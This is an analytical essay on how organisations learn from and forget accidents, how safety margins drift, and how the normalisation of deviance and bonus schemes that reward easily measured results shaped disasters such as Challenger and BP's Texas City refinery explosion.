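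The best evidence on timing comes from coal mines. *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (Madsen, 2009) examined fatal accidents at US mines between 1983 and 2006, of which there were 938 across 20,864 mines, according to BYU News' *On 2-year-anniversary of disaster*. A fatal accident reduced the likelihood of another at the same mine by about 85% over the next two years. The effect then faded, and after about five years the mine was as dangerous as before the accident.

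Madsen could not determine from the data why the lessons of accidents faded at the mines, but pointed out that 37% of mine employees leave each year. If everyone were equally likely to leave, 40% of the people working at a mine during an accident would still be there after two years, and 10% after five. New employees probably leave more often than long-serving ones, so the people who were there for an accident may leave more slowly than this.

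Mine operators also learned from accidents at other mines. One fatal accident reduced the likelihood of another at any US mine by about 2.5% to 3%. This effect grew stronger after three or four years, probably because new regulations took time to introduce, and then faded.

The small effect on other mines could save more lives than the large effect at the mine that had the accident. A typical mine has a fatal accident about once in 250 years, a 0.4% chance each year. In an industry of 1,000 such mines, a 2.5% reduction prevents about 0.1 fatal accidents a year (1,000 × 0.4% × 2.5%). An 85% reduction at one mine prevents 0.0034 (0.4% × 85%), about a thirtieth as many.

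Liu and Triantis, in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors*, built a simulation of the whole cycle. In their model, a serious error raises attention to safety, which then drains away in proportion to how much is left:

Attention lost per year = A / T

Here A is the current level of attention and T, in years, sets how slowly it fades. If T is 2 and an accident raises attention to 100, it falls to 61 after one year, 37 after two and 8 after five. The firm's knowledge of safety follows attention with a delay. A mine could therefore stay safe for a while after its managers' attention had started to fade, which would fit the two good years that Madsen found.

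In Liu and Triantis's simulation, firms that emphasised safety had fewer errors and so learned less from failure. Liu and Triantis used no new data, and their result follows from assumptions they took from earlier research. Still, it suggests that a careful firm's success removes the reminders that keep people careful.

### Which accidents teach most

At the mines, a minor accident reduced the likelihood of a fatal one by only 7%, and only for a year. The evidence from airlines is mixed on whether firms learn more from worse accidents. In *Learning from Complexity*, Haunschild and Sullivan (2002) studied 1,346 accidents and incidents at 310 US airlines between 1983 and 1997. Airlines whose earlier events had been more severe went on to have more events, perhaps because severe events are more common at dangerous airlines. The opposite was true of airlines that flew few types of aircraft.

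Haunschild and Sullivan were mainly interested in whether an airline learns more from events with varied causes. They sorted the causes into 23 categories and measured variety with this formula:

Variety = −Σ p × ln(p)

Here p is the share of the causes in each category, and Σ means the sum over all categories. An accident with two mechanical causes and one pilot error scores 0.64, while an accident with one mechanical cause, one pilot error and one maintenance error scores 1.10.

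Airlines whose past events had more varied causes had fewer events afterwards. The average was 4.07 events per 100,000 departures, and an increase of one standard deviation (a typical difference between airlines) in the variety of causes within each event was associated with 0.88 fewer. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of past events was associated with only about 0.2 fewer.

One airline executive told the researchers about two accidents within a year that seemed unrelated. In one, a pilot took off without having the aircraft de-iced. In the other, mechanics forgot to replace covers on the engines, which then lost their oil in flight. If both had been pilot errors, the airline might have blamed the pilots and stopped there. Because the accidents were different, its investigators looked further and found that both the pilot and the mechanics had been hurrying in a company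 that prized on-time departures.

The major carriers did not seem to benefit from variety in their own events. Airlines with many types of aircraft improved as the industry gained flying experience, while those with few types learned more from their own varied events. The major carriers may have specialist departments that study other airlines' accidents, or regulators may press them harder. But the measure of industry experience was total miles flown, which also rises as aircraft technology and regulation improve, so this result is weaker evidence of learning from others than the mining study provides.

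To allow for forgetting in their study of airlines, Haunschild and Sullivan gave events from the previous year full weight, those from two years before a weight of two-thirds, and those from three years before a weight of one-third. This fitted the data better than counting all past events equally, but other weightings gave similar results, so we cannot tell from the study exactly how fast the lesson fades.

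Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, found that organisations launching rockets learned more from failures than from successes and remembered those lessons longer. They studied more than 4,600 launches between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. After a year, the organisations retained 89% of what they had learned from failures but only 34% from successes. If they kept forgetting at the same rate, they would still retain 56% of what they had learned from failures after five years, far more than at the coal mines.

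Organisations probably remember failures longer than successes because people investigate failures and write down what they find. University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) contrasts two shuttle flights that faced much the same danger. When insulation broke off during a launch of Atlantis and damaged a booster, the mission still succeeded and NASA investigated little. When the same thing happened to Columbia, the seven crew members died and investigators recommended 29 changes.

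### Learning or luck

A firm's record tends to improve after an unusually bad year even if it has changed nothing, an effect called regression to the mean. This is a problem for studies of learning, as it is for studies of inspections. Suppose 100 airlines average three incidents a year each and never learn. In any one year, about eight of them will have six or more by chance. Those eight will average three again the following year, so a researcher who followed only them would see their incidents fall by at least half.

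Haunschild and Sullivan considered whether regression to the mean could explain one of their findings, that repeated errors of one type led to fewer of that type later. They found this only for accidents with a single cause, and argued that regression to the mean would have affected the others too. Their main finding about varied causes takes account of how many events an airline had. But airlines with more events usually had more kinds of cause in total (a correlation of 0.82). The result for variety within each event is more convincing because that variety was less closely correlated with the number of events (0.58).

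*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* identifies a related flaw in the usual statistical method, which predicts each outcome from an organisation's running totals of past successes and failures. The researchers generated sets of 1,000 random outcomes with a constant 1% chance of failure, so no learning was possible. In most sets, the method still found statistically significant learning from failure.

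This happens because a run of successes always separates one failure from the next. The next failure comes at the end of the run, when the total of successes is highest and the total of failures has not changed, so successes appear to make failure more likely. Because the real chance of failure is constant, the method offsets this apparent effect with an opposite one, in which past failures appear to make another failure less likely.

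The researchers then studied US liver transplants. The usual method suggested that transplant centres learned from patients who died within a day of surgery, but it showed an effect about twice as large, on average, when the researchers assigned deaths at random. When they looked instead at whether the previous patient had died, the next patient's risk was 0.74 percentage points higher after a death, from a base of about 1.1%. Perhaps some centres were having a period of worse results, which could hide any learning. Surgeons also expect to lose some patients, so a death may change their behaviour less than a disaster changes a mine's.

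*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* lists the airline and rocket studies and Baum and Dahlin's railroad study among those that used similar methods, but it does not claim to refute them, because their details differ. Madsen and Desai's result seems most vulnerable to the paper's criticism, since they used both running totals. The paper recommends counting only failures, and only over a recent period of fixed length. Haunschild and Sullivan's three-year window is closer to this. In simulations, the recommended method correctly estimated how much learning there was, including when there was none.

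The timing of the improvement also suggests that it came from learning and not only from luck. If it were only regression to the mean, a mine would return to its usual level of danger straight after an accident and stay there. The mines Madsen studied instead became much safer than usual and then slowly returned to normal. The 85% figure could still be too high, because fatal accidents are so rare that it is hard to know how dangerous a mine was beforehand.

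The evidence from drug companies' patents is open to a similar doubt. If serious errors tend to follow periods of unusually intense innovation, as Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler's theory implies, patent applications would probably fall after an error even if it didn't change anyone's priorities. Researchers could check for this by comparing companies that had applied for patents at the same unusually high rate, only some of which then had a serious error.

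A stronger test for mines would use events in which chance decided whether anyone died, such as roof falls of similar size that killed somebody at one mine and hit an empty tunnel at another. Both groups of mines would have been about equally dangerous, so regression to the mean should affect them equally. If the mines with deaths then became safer than the others, the deaths probably caused the change. Following both groups for more than five years would show whether it lasted.

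## How safety margins erode without a decision to lower them

Drift is the gradual loss of safety margin through many small decisions that make sense locally and that nobody thinks of as decisions about safety. Executives who cancel an extra inspection day know they have done it, but drift can happen in a firm where everyone believes they are being careful. This makes it hard to stop and hard to study.

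### Three boundaries

The best-known model of drift comes from Jens Rasmussen, an engineer who spent decades studying industrial risk at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he described the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. They mark the points beyond which the firm spends so much that it fails, staff have more work than they will accept, and the work is no longer safe, so an accident may follow.

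Inside the space, people have a good deal of freedom to try different methods, because no set of instructions covers every situation. Rasmussen compared this variation to the random movement of molecules in a gas, but two pressures give it a direction. Managers push for lower costs, which moves the work away from economic failure, and workers look for methods that need less effort, which moves it away from overload. Together, these pressures tend to move the work towards the boundary of safe operation.

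For example, a maintenance crew that has to check 40 valves before each start-up might run short of time one morning and check only 38. The plant runs normally, so the crew concludes that 38 is enough. If the crew cuts its checks by 5% each year, after ten years it will be doing about 60% of the original number, although no single year's cut would have looked important.

Managers find out fairly quickly when they approach either of the other two boundaries, because the accounts show a loss or the staff complain. But nobody knows exactly where work becomes unsafe, and a crew that checks too few valves may see no consequences for years.

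Dangerous plants usually have several layers of protection, so that an accident requires several failures at once. Rasmussen argued that this makes drift harder to notice, because neglecting one layer has no visible effect while the others still work. How much one department can safely neglect also depends on what other departments have neglected. Suppose a plant has three independent barriers, each of which fails 1% of the time when needed, and neglect raises a barrier's failure rate to 50%:

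| Neglected barriers | Chance that all three fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| One | 1 in 20,000 |
| Two | 1 in 400 |
| All three | 1 in 8 |

A manager who neglects one safety barrier may reasonably think that a 1 in 20,000 chance of an accident is still tiny. But if two other managers have neglected their own barriers for the same reason, the true chance is 1 in 8.

Rasmussen found this pattern in the loss of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. Equipment added at the shipyard, overloaded trucks and excess passengers had all made the ship less stable. The company had also moved the ship to Zeebrugge, where the berth required a different docking procedure, and its managers put the crew under time pressure. The people making these decisions worked in different departments and companies, and each was trying to keep costs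 down. None of them could easily see the combined effect. Rasmussen argued that one person's act can set off an accident in such a situation, but that if that person had acted differently, something else would probably have set it off later.

He therefore thought it unhelpful to explain accidents by asking who broke a rule. People rarely follow every rule exactly, which is why civil servants can disrupt an office by "working to rule". After an accident, investigators can nearly always find someone who did not follow an instruction, often because they were doing what everyone else did.

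Rasmussen also doubted that widening the safety margin would help for long, because people adapt to it. Drivers with better brakes, for example, may drive faster. A safety campaign can counter the pressure to cut costs, but only while it lasts. He preferred to show people where the boundary is and let them practise working near it, which he thought might be safer than relying on a large margin that would shrink unpredictably.

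Drift is a tendency that some organisations seem able to resist. A World Bank workshop in 1989 described "high reliability organizations" that had learned to work efficiently and safely close to the limit. Rasmussen's model does not predict how often organisations succeed in resisting drift.

### The maintenance trap

In Rasmussen's model, cost pressure pushes steadily on the people doing the work. Nelson Repenning and John Sterman, two management researchers at MIT, described how a firm's response to that pressure can increase the pressure. As *The Capability Trap* summarises the process, managers who need a quick improvement in results get people to work harder at production and spend less time on maintenance, improvement and learning. The firm's equipment and skills then deteriorate, its results get worse, and the managers press people to produce even more.

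Suppose a factory runs for 100 hours a week, spends 10 of them on maintenance, and makes 10 units in each of the other 90, for a weekly output of 900 units. Head office then raises the weekly target to 950. The managers can meet it by cutting maintenance hours, but each weekly hour they cut slows the machines by 0.6% by the following month.

| Month | Units per hour | Maintenance hours | Weekly output |
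|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 5 | 950 |
| 2 | 9.7 | 2 | 951 |
| 3 | 9.2 | 0 | 923 |
| 4 | 8.7 | 0 | 868 |

The managers meet the target for two months. By the fourth month, the factory does no maintenance and still makes less than it did at the start. If they restore the full 10 hours, weekly output will immediately fall further, to about 781, and will recover only as the machines improve. A manager with a target to meet next month will find it very hard to justify restoring those hours.

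Managers may also misunderstand what went wrong. In *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors*, Repenning and Sterman studied one firm's attempts to improve two of its main processes. They concluded that success depended on what managers blamed for poor results and on how long an investment in improvement took to produce results. In the example, output rises as soon as the managers demand more, so they may decide that the staff had not been trying. The damage appears a month later and looks like a new problem.

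Maintenance also earns people little recognition, as Repenning and Sterman (2001) point out in the title of their article, *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*. A mechanic who replaces a pump before it breaks has no breakdown to point to.

The theory came from manufacturing, where poor maintenance eventually reduces output. *The Capability Trap* also applies it to the collapse of the I-35 bridge in Minneapolis, child abuse and US health care. The problem may be even worse for safety equipment than for factory machines, because a worn emergency valve does not slow production. Managers who postpone replacing it therefore see no fall in output that might have warned them.

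### Getting used to a departure from the standard

Engineers sometimes notice a safety problem, discuss it openly and still come to accept it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how this happened before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and in 1996 she named the process the normalisation of deviance. Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023) summarise her definition in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*: departures from a standard gradually become acceptable because they seem to cause no harm. Each accepted departure becomes the new normal, and people judge the next one against it. The process continues until someone from outside intervenes or something goes wrong.

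Drift is a change in how safe the work is, while normalisation of deviance is a change in what people regard as acceptable. A plant can drift without normalisation if its pipes corrode behind insulation where nobody looks. Inspectors normalise the corrosion if they find it but approve the pipes each year because none has burst yet.

Deliberate rule-breaking differs from normalising a problem because the person still accepts that the standard applies. A supervisor who skips a pressure test and invents the result is hiding the omission because they know the test should have been done. People who have normalised a problem often record it in full, since they see nothing to hide.

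*A Systematic Review of Multilevel Influenced Risk-Taking in Helicopter and Small Airplane* quotes one pilot who said that after weeks of flying in fog and rain, "you get accustomed to it". Another thought that pilots had to "turn a blind eye to some of it" or the business would not be productive, which sounds more like a conscious trade-off. Some pilots were paid only if they completed a flight as scheduled. Managers could also draw a pilot in gradually by suggesting a short flight to look at the weather, after which the pilot would often continue.

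### The O-rings

The shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments to keep hot gas from escaping. Each joint had a primary ring and a backup. NASA had classed the seals as "Criticality 1", meaning a failure was likely to destroy the shuttle or kill its crew.

After some of the early flights, engineers found that hot gas had eroded primary rings. Sedlar and colleagues report that this happened on 14 of the 24 missions before the disaster, including nine of the last ten, so the problem was becoming more common. In most of the later cases, gas had also leaked past the primary ring.

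Engineers then found erosion on the secondary rings too. This should have been especially worrying, because having a secondary ring as backup was a reason to tolerate damage to the primary one. Engineers raised the problem several times, but NASA's managers judged the risk acceptable and did not fix the problem.

The Criticality 1 rating was officially a constraint on launching, which managers acknowledged but repeatedly waived, citing the success of earlier missions. Morton Thiokol, the contractor responsible for the boosters, suggested that NASA consider the O-ring problem "closed", although the company did not expect to solve it soon. One of the booster managers later explained that erosion was "no longer considered an anomaly to be resolved before the next flight".

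On 27 January 1986, the evening before Challenger's launch, the forecast was for about −1 °C. In an emergency teleconference with NASA, Thiokol engineers argued against launching because they feared the cold would stop the O-rings from sealing properly. They did not have enough data to know whether the O-rings would work below 12 °C. NASA had already postponed the launch several times, and its leaders did not accept the lack of data as a reason for another delay and told the engineers to provide evidence for their concern.

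Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, describe this as a reversal of the burden of proof. Earlier in the programme, engineers had to show that the shuttle was safe before it could fly, but now, to stop a launch, they had to show that it was unsafe. Because tests were missing, the data could not settle the question either way, so the new rule allowed a launch that the earlier one would have stopped.

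Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts.

Seventeen years later, NASA lost Columbia to another problem it already knew about. Insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank on at least 30 earlier missions. Engineers first treated the foam loss as an in-flight anomaly, but months before the accident NASA downgraded it to an "action item". Foam then made a hole in Columbia's wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up on re-entry on 1 February 2003.

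Sedlar and colleagues also describe a study of the anomalies that staff reported throughout the shuttle programme. Reports declined before each of the two disasters. The study's researchers thought it more likely that staff had stopped reporting problems they had come to see as normal than that engineers had fixed more problems.

### What 24 safe flights proved

NASA's managers had some reason to think that 24 successful flights were reassuring, but the flights proved much less than they seemed to. If the chance of losing the shuttle is p on every flight, and the flights are independent, the chance of completing 24 without a loss is:

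(1 − p)^24

If the shuttle had failed on about 11.7% of flights, it would have had a 5% chance of completing its first 24 without a loss. The record was therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 12%, or one loss in every eight or nine flights. At a 3% failure rate, the chance of completing the first 24 would have been 48%.

By the end of the programme in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, about 1.5%. If that had been the true rate from the beginning, NASA would have had a 70% chance of 24 safe flights in a row. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one flight in 1,000 would fail, NASA would have needed about 3,000 flights without a loss.

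The evidence that erosion was harmless was even weaker. It came only from the 14 flights with erosion, and the shuttle's survival on all 14 is compatible with a loss rate of up to 19%. None of these calculations applies to a launch at −1 °C, because the earlier flights were in warmer weather.

The erosion was also evidence that something was wrong with the design. Suppose an engineer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the joint is badly flawed. A flawed joint would erode on 60% of flights and destroy the shuttle on 4%, while a sound one would erode on 5% and destroy it on 0.1%. If the shuttle returns from its next flight and the engineer considers only that, the estimated chance of a flaw falls slightly, to 9.6%. If the engineer also considers that a ring eroded on that flight, it rises to 56%.

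### Why near misses reassure people

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but by luck did not. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested whether people treat such events as warnings or as successes. They asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and both ratings differed significantly from the rating after a failure. Only luck separated the near miss from the failure, so participants were judging the manager on something outside the manager's control.

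In further experiments, Dillon and Tinsley examined how information about near misses affects people's decisions. In one, everyone received the same data about failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about near misses. In another, students made day-by-day decisions about operating a vehicle, using estimates of how much damage its wheels might suffer, and their pay depended on the results. People with information about near misses chose a riskier option more often than people without it.

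This can be reasonable. If a bridge survives a flood, its owner has learned something about the bridge's strength and could worry a little less about the next flood. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation but found that participants felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the chance of failure. A manager might therefore know the correct figure and still not be worried enough to act on it.

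Expertise does not seem to prevent this. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* describes a study in which members of the public and specialists in risk analysis and natural disasters decided how much insurance to buy. In both groups, people who had experienced a near miss bought less, and some bought none. Participants were also less willing to evacuate before a hurricane if they had escaped an earlier one by chance.

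These experiments all measure individual decisions, usually about imaginary situations. NASA's launch decisions involved many people, formal reviews and years of discussion, any of which could have corrected or strengthened an individual's mistake. The experiments make Vaughan's account of Challenger more believable, but they don't show how much this error contributed to the decision to launch.

### Making a near miss feel like a warning

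How people respond to a near miss depends on how they interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people who see one as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger of later situations. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, explains the paper's distinction between "resilient" near misses, in which people's precautions seem to have worked, and "vulnerable" ones, in which only luck saved them. The same event can be either, depending on which facts a report emphasises.

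According to Sandman, people who learn of a resilient near miss take substantially fewer precautions, while those who learn of a vulnerable one take about as many as people who have heard of no near miss. So even a safety manager's report that stresses how lucky everyone was may only stop people from becoming less careful.

*Take a risk or proceed with caution* (2020) reports three studies in which people who focus on preventing losses saw more risk in a near miss than others did. A firm could choose such people to review incidents, although managers may soon stop listening to a reviewer who worries about everything.

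Senior managers may also change what other staff notice. *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events* links NASA's safety climate to its reporting of near misses, using anomalies recorded on unmanned missions between 1989 and 2010, according to Design World. Reporting also improved when NASA's leaders emphasised the importance of the projects. One of the researchers told BYU News that leaders had to back up what they said, because employees are good at working out what managers really value.

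That evidence comes from real missions, but the number of recorded anomalies depends on both how many occur and how often people report them. NASA's leaders may also have talked most about safety when missions were having more problems, in which case those problems would account for some of the extra reports.

Airlines have better reporting systems than most industries, but Peter Madsen, who studied airlines with Dillon and Tinsley, told Newswise that near misses considered harmless might still be "slipping through the cracks". He advised airlines to re-examine events they once considered unacceptable but now accept because they happen so often. According to Georgetown University, the researchers think this is difficult because success tends to make organisations complacent.

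*Sailing Too Close to the Wind* (2024) proposes using patients' reports to detect drift in hospitals. Patients have not spent years getting used to how a ward works, so they may notice problems that its staff no longer see. But they may miss dangerous departures from procedure, since few know the correct procedure.

### Cases chosen because they ended badly

Most of the evidence for drift and normalisation comes from organisations that had a disaster. Rasmussen, for example, based his account of organisations moving towards the boundary of safe operation on court reports about accidents including Bhopal, Chernobyl and Zeebrugge. An investigator who knows that a seal failed will search the files for earlier signs of trouble with that seal and probably find some. Sandman, in *Interpreting Near Misses*, calls this hindsight bias and points out that near misses get less attention when no accident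 follows.

If 80 of 100 chemical plants have gradually relaxed their standards, and five of the 100 explode over ten years for unrelated reasons, investigators will still find relaxed standards at about four of the five. Their reports will convincingly blame those standards. They could discover their mistake only by inspecting the plants that did not explode.

NASA's engineers also dealt with many other anomalies on the shuttle. If most of those never caused an accident, the O-ring reports would have looked much less exceptional in 1985 than they do now. This makes it harder to tell which of today's accepted problems will cause the next disaster. It does not excuse the launch, because the erosion was getting worse and the seals were critical.

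Barkett and colleagues argue that AI developers show the same pattern, but they accept part of this criticism. They chose Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that the cases show "how the dynamics operate, not how often they end in failure".

Three Mile Island illustrates another problem with relying on cases. In 1979, a relief valve stuck open and led to a partial meltdown. Barkett and colleagues emphasise that operators had become used to handling small faults without reporting or analysing them. Researchers more often explain the accident by the reactor's complexity, which produced a combination of faults and confusing instrument readings that no one had expected. Barkett and colleagues consider the two explanations complementary, and they may be right, but a single accident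 cannot show how much each contributed.

In a review, Sedlar and colleagues searched four academic databases for normalisation of deviance and related terms. They found 147 papers and kept 33 that applied the idea to safety in high-risk industries, leaving out papers that discussed only the shuttle disasters. The papers they kept repeatedly connected normalisation with production pressure, organisational culture and a lack of bad consequences.

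The review shows that researchers in many industries have found the concept of normalisation useful and tend to describe it in similar ways. It cannot show how common normalisation is or how much it increases the risk of an accident. Most of the papers were conceptual, so Sedlar and colleagues did not use a formal tool to assess their quality. They also found the papers by searching for the concept's name, so they probably missed studies of firms that kept to their standards under heavy pressure, because such studies would have had little reason to use the term.

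Barkett and colleagues say the review by Sedlar and colleagues found consistent evidence in every sector it examined, and suggest that these dynamics occur in any organisation managing risk under competitive pressure. The review is not strong enough to support that. Sedlar and colleagues call their framework preliminary and hope it will guide research using primary data. The University of Aberdeen describes a later stage of the project, which tests the framework on real incidents in the energy industry. That should improve the evidence, but the researchers would also need to study comparable operations that had no incident.

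Records of how standards change over time in ordinary firms are mostly missing. Researchers could count overdue inspections and waived requirements every month at many plants, most of which would never have a serious accident. They could then see whether waivers increase when orders rise, whether they later fall back, and whether plants with more waivers go on to have more leaks and fires. The interviews with pilots cover everyday flying, so they avoid some of the bias in accident reports, but they do not measure how behaviour changed over the years.

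### Drift or calculation

Barkett and colleagues, following Vaughan, reject the "amoral calculator" model for the Challenger launch. They describe the people who approved the launch as competent and experienced, and as sincerely believing that it was safe. Some people prefer the amoral calculator model because they think drift is too kind an explanation. In their view, managers skip a precaution they know matters when it costs more than the likely penalty.

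A purely selfish manager also had good reason to delay the launch. If another delay cost $1 million and a disaster would cost $3 billion, launching made financial sense only if the cold raised the chance of a disaster by less than 1 in 3,000. The managers could have believed this, but the flight record could not have justified it. A manager who weighs costs carefully can still make a terrible decision if normalisation, through years of tolerated erosion, has made the risk seem tiny.

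The Boeing 737 MAX is harder to classify. Barkett and colleagues describe a flight-control system called MCAS that began as a minor feature for rare situations. Boeing gradually gave it more power over the aircraft and let it depend on a single sensor, and someone judged each change acceptable, which looks like normalisation.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, emphasise Boeing's incentives instead, writing that business pressure caused the company to suppress many safety activities related to the system. Boeing argued to regulators that the system's success on a military tanker was sufficient evidence, although it worked differently on the MAX in important ways that pilots did not know about. Barkett and colleagues themselves write that Boeing's engineers knew the risks, which fits poorly with the idea that everyone sincerely believed the aircraft was safe.

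People in a firm can know about a hazard and fail to act on it without deciding to ignore it. Kroll and colleagues argue that the dangers behind many famous disasters were well known beforehand, but they attribute the failure to act to social, political and economic conditions and generally assume that the people involved acted in good faith. One engineer may understand a hazard while the executive who could fix it never hears of it, a problem Vaughan called structural secrecy.

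Studies of larger groups of firms offer some support for the idea that managers calculate. US coal-mine owners already knew about their safety violations, but reduced them once investors could easily see them too. The link between earnings pressure and injuries was also weaker where injuries cost employers more. Both findings suggest that managers can be more careful when they have more to lose from carelessness. But the mining result also fits Vaughan's theory, since an investor seeing the violations for the first time would not have got used to them.

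The dispute matters for what regulators should do. Higher fines should deter managers who knowingly take risks, but they will do much less where managers believe there is almost no risk, because even a very large fine matters little to someone who does not expect to pay it. Those managers need an outsider to re-examine the problems they have accepted, and a rule that stops the work until the managers can show it is safe.

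## What happens when pay follows the goal that is easier to measure

A firm can also try to make managers careful by paying them for it. But some results are much easier to measure than others. A refinery manager can check every evening how many barrels the plant has produced, but can't read the chance of an explosion off a gauge.

### Ten hours and two tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled an employee who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A bonus makes the employee work harder, but because time spent on one task leaves less for the others, it also draws attention to the tasks that earn the bonus.

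Suppose a plant manager divides ten hours a day between production and maintenance, and the firm can measure only production. The manager cares about the machines. Doing a first hour of maintenance is worth $50 to the manager personally, a second $40, a third $30, a fourth $20, a fifth $10, and any more nothing. If the firm pays a bonus of $15 for each hour of production, the manager will still do four hours of maintenance. If it pays $45, the manager will do only one. Each hour of production earns the firm $1,000, and neglected machines cause more breakdowns and accidents:

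| Bonus per hour of production | Hours of production | Hours of maintenance | Average daily loss from breakdowns and accidents | Left for the firm after losses and bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | $800 | $4,200 |
| $15 | 6 | 4 | $1,200 | $4,710 |
| $45 | 9 | 1 | $6,000 | $2,595 |

The small bonus helps the firm, but the large one harms it on average, and the worst losses may not come for years. Until something breaks, the accounts will show $8,595 a day with the large bonus and $5,910 with the small one, so the owners will probably conclude that the large bonus is working.

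Holmstrom and Milgrom also worked out how big the bonus should be. If the firm can measure production exactly, their formula reduces to:

Best bonus = B₁ − d × B₂

Here B₁ and B₂ are what an extra hour of production and of maintenance are worth to the firm, and d is how many hours of maintenance the manager gives up for each extra hour of production, which can be less than one because the manager may also work longer. If those hours are worth $1,000 and $1,500, and d is a half, the best bonus is $250. If d is two-thirds, the best bonus is zero. When doing one task makes the other easier, d is negative and the firm should pay more for output. Safety and production may have helped each other in this way in the factories that Pagell and colleagues studied, where managers ran both through one system.

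In a stricter version of the model, the manager finds both tasks equally tiring and has no preference between them. With any production bonus, however small, the manager then spends all their time on production. If maintenance is essential, the firm does best to pay a fixed wage and tell the manager how to divide the day.

Holmstrom and Milgrom thought this could explain why so many employees get no performance pay. In fast food, for example, managers of company-owned restaurants typically had none, while franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales. A franchisee who neglects the restaurant reduces the value of their own business, so a strong incentive to sell is less dangerous. Ownership gives much less protection when the neglect would mainly hurt strangers.

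In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr described this mistake as rewarding A while hoping for B. Boettger and Greer (1994) replied in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals, and may be wise to reward one and hope for the other. The small bonus in the table fits their argument, since the manager still does four hours of unrewarded maintenance. But the manager does this only because the bonus is small and he or she cares about the machines.

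### Texas City

Paying for safety as well can fail to solve the problem if the firm measures the wrong kind of safety. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower. Flammable liquid escaped from a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud, which an idling vehicle probably ignited. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the explosion killed 15 people and injured 180, most of whom had no need to be nearby during the restart.

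BP already linked pay to safety. The board found that costs made up 50% of the refinery's bonus plan and safety 10%. In 2003–4 the plan's only safety measure was the rate of recordable injuries, which does not include deaths. A second inquiry, the Baker Panel (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007), put the usual share for safety at 30%, possibly because it examined the plan after the explosion. The two inquiries agreed that BP was rewarding reductions in everyday injuries rather than improvements in process safety.

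In July 2004, the refinery reported its best injury rate ever. Yet between 2002 and 2004, leaks of oil, gas or chemicals from its equipment rose from 399 to 607 a year. Staff also completed only 79% of repairs and other actions to improve process safety on time in 2004, down from 95% in 2002.

BP's senior managers took the injury rate as a sign that the Texas City refinery was becoming safer. Three workers died there in 2004, but managers raised the site's bonuses. One executive told the U.S. Chemical Safety Board that the company's leaders had considered intervening further at the refinery but decided against it because injury rates had improved. Six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that its safety performance so far that year might be the best ever.

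After three incidents at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 2000, three BP engineers, one of whom managed process safety at Texas City, wrote that days lost to injury were a poor guide to process safety. The regulator, OSHA, made a similar mistake. CBS News reported that the board found OSHA had paid less attention to rare disasters because it focused on sites with high injury rates.

Consultants who surveyed the refinery shortly before the explosion heard that managers were "too worried about seat belts". An injury counted against the manager in charge at the time, but the consequences of a postponed repair might appear only after that manager had moved on. Even a manager who understood process safety therefore had a reason to put preventing injuries first.

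It is hard to say how much of this was due to pay. Maintenance spending at Texas City fell by 41% between 1992 and 1999, and a better bonus plan would not have replaced the missing money. BP's five US refineries also had broadly similar bonus plans but very different safety cultures. In a Baker Panel survey, 95% of employees at Cherry Point thought their refinery encouraged people to raise concerns about process safety, compared with 67% at Toledo. Local managers can evidently do a lot to offset a poor bonus plan or worsen its effects.

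### Fewer injuries or fewer reports

An injury rate can also improve because people stop reporting injuries. BP's refineries paid bonuses of about 6% of base pay to hourly workers and up to 40% to plant managers, based on the whole site's results. Suppose 1,000 workers each earn $60,000 and a tenth of their bonus depends on the injury rate. Each has $360 at stake, for a total of $360,000. A worker with a cut hand may keep quiet to avoid costing colleagues money, and a supervisor may prefer not to hear about it.

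Texas City had a reporting problem. A business plan written days before the explosion warned that the site was not reporting all incidents "in fear of consequences", and three of the eight earlier incidents involving the vent system that failed were missing from every BP database. But people seem to have been afraid mainly of punishment, and the vent system incidents were releases, not injuries. This evidence shows that the refinery's records were unreliable, but not that the bonus was the reason.

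In *Risky Rewards* (2015), Andrew Hopkins and Sarah Maslen studied bonus schemes in several hazardous industries. They argued that the schemes mostly reward financial results, and that the safety portion tends to depend on injuries rather than on how well managers control the risk of a major accident. They relied partly on interviews, which can show what managers pay attention to but not whether a different scheme would have prevented an accident.

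### Transocean's best year

Five years after Texas City, Transocean also paid safety bonuses for a year in which it had a disaster. It owned the Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 workers and causing a huge oil spill. In a filing on executive pay the following April, the company claimed an "exemplary statistical safety record" for 2010, as Gilbert and Tracy (2011) reported in *“2010 Safest Year In Company History” Says Transocean*.

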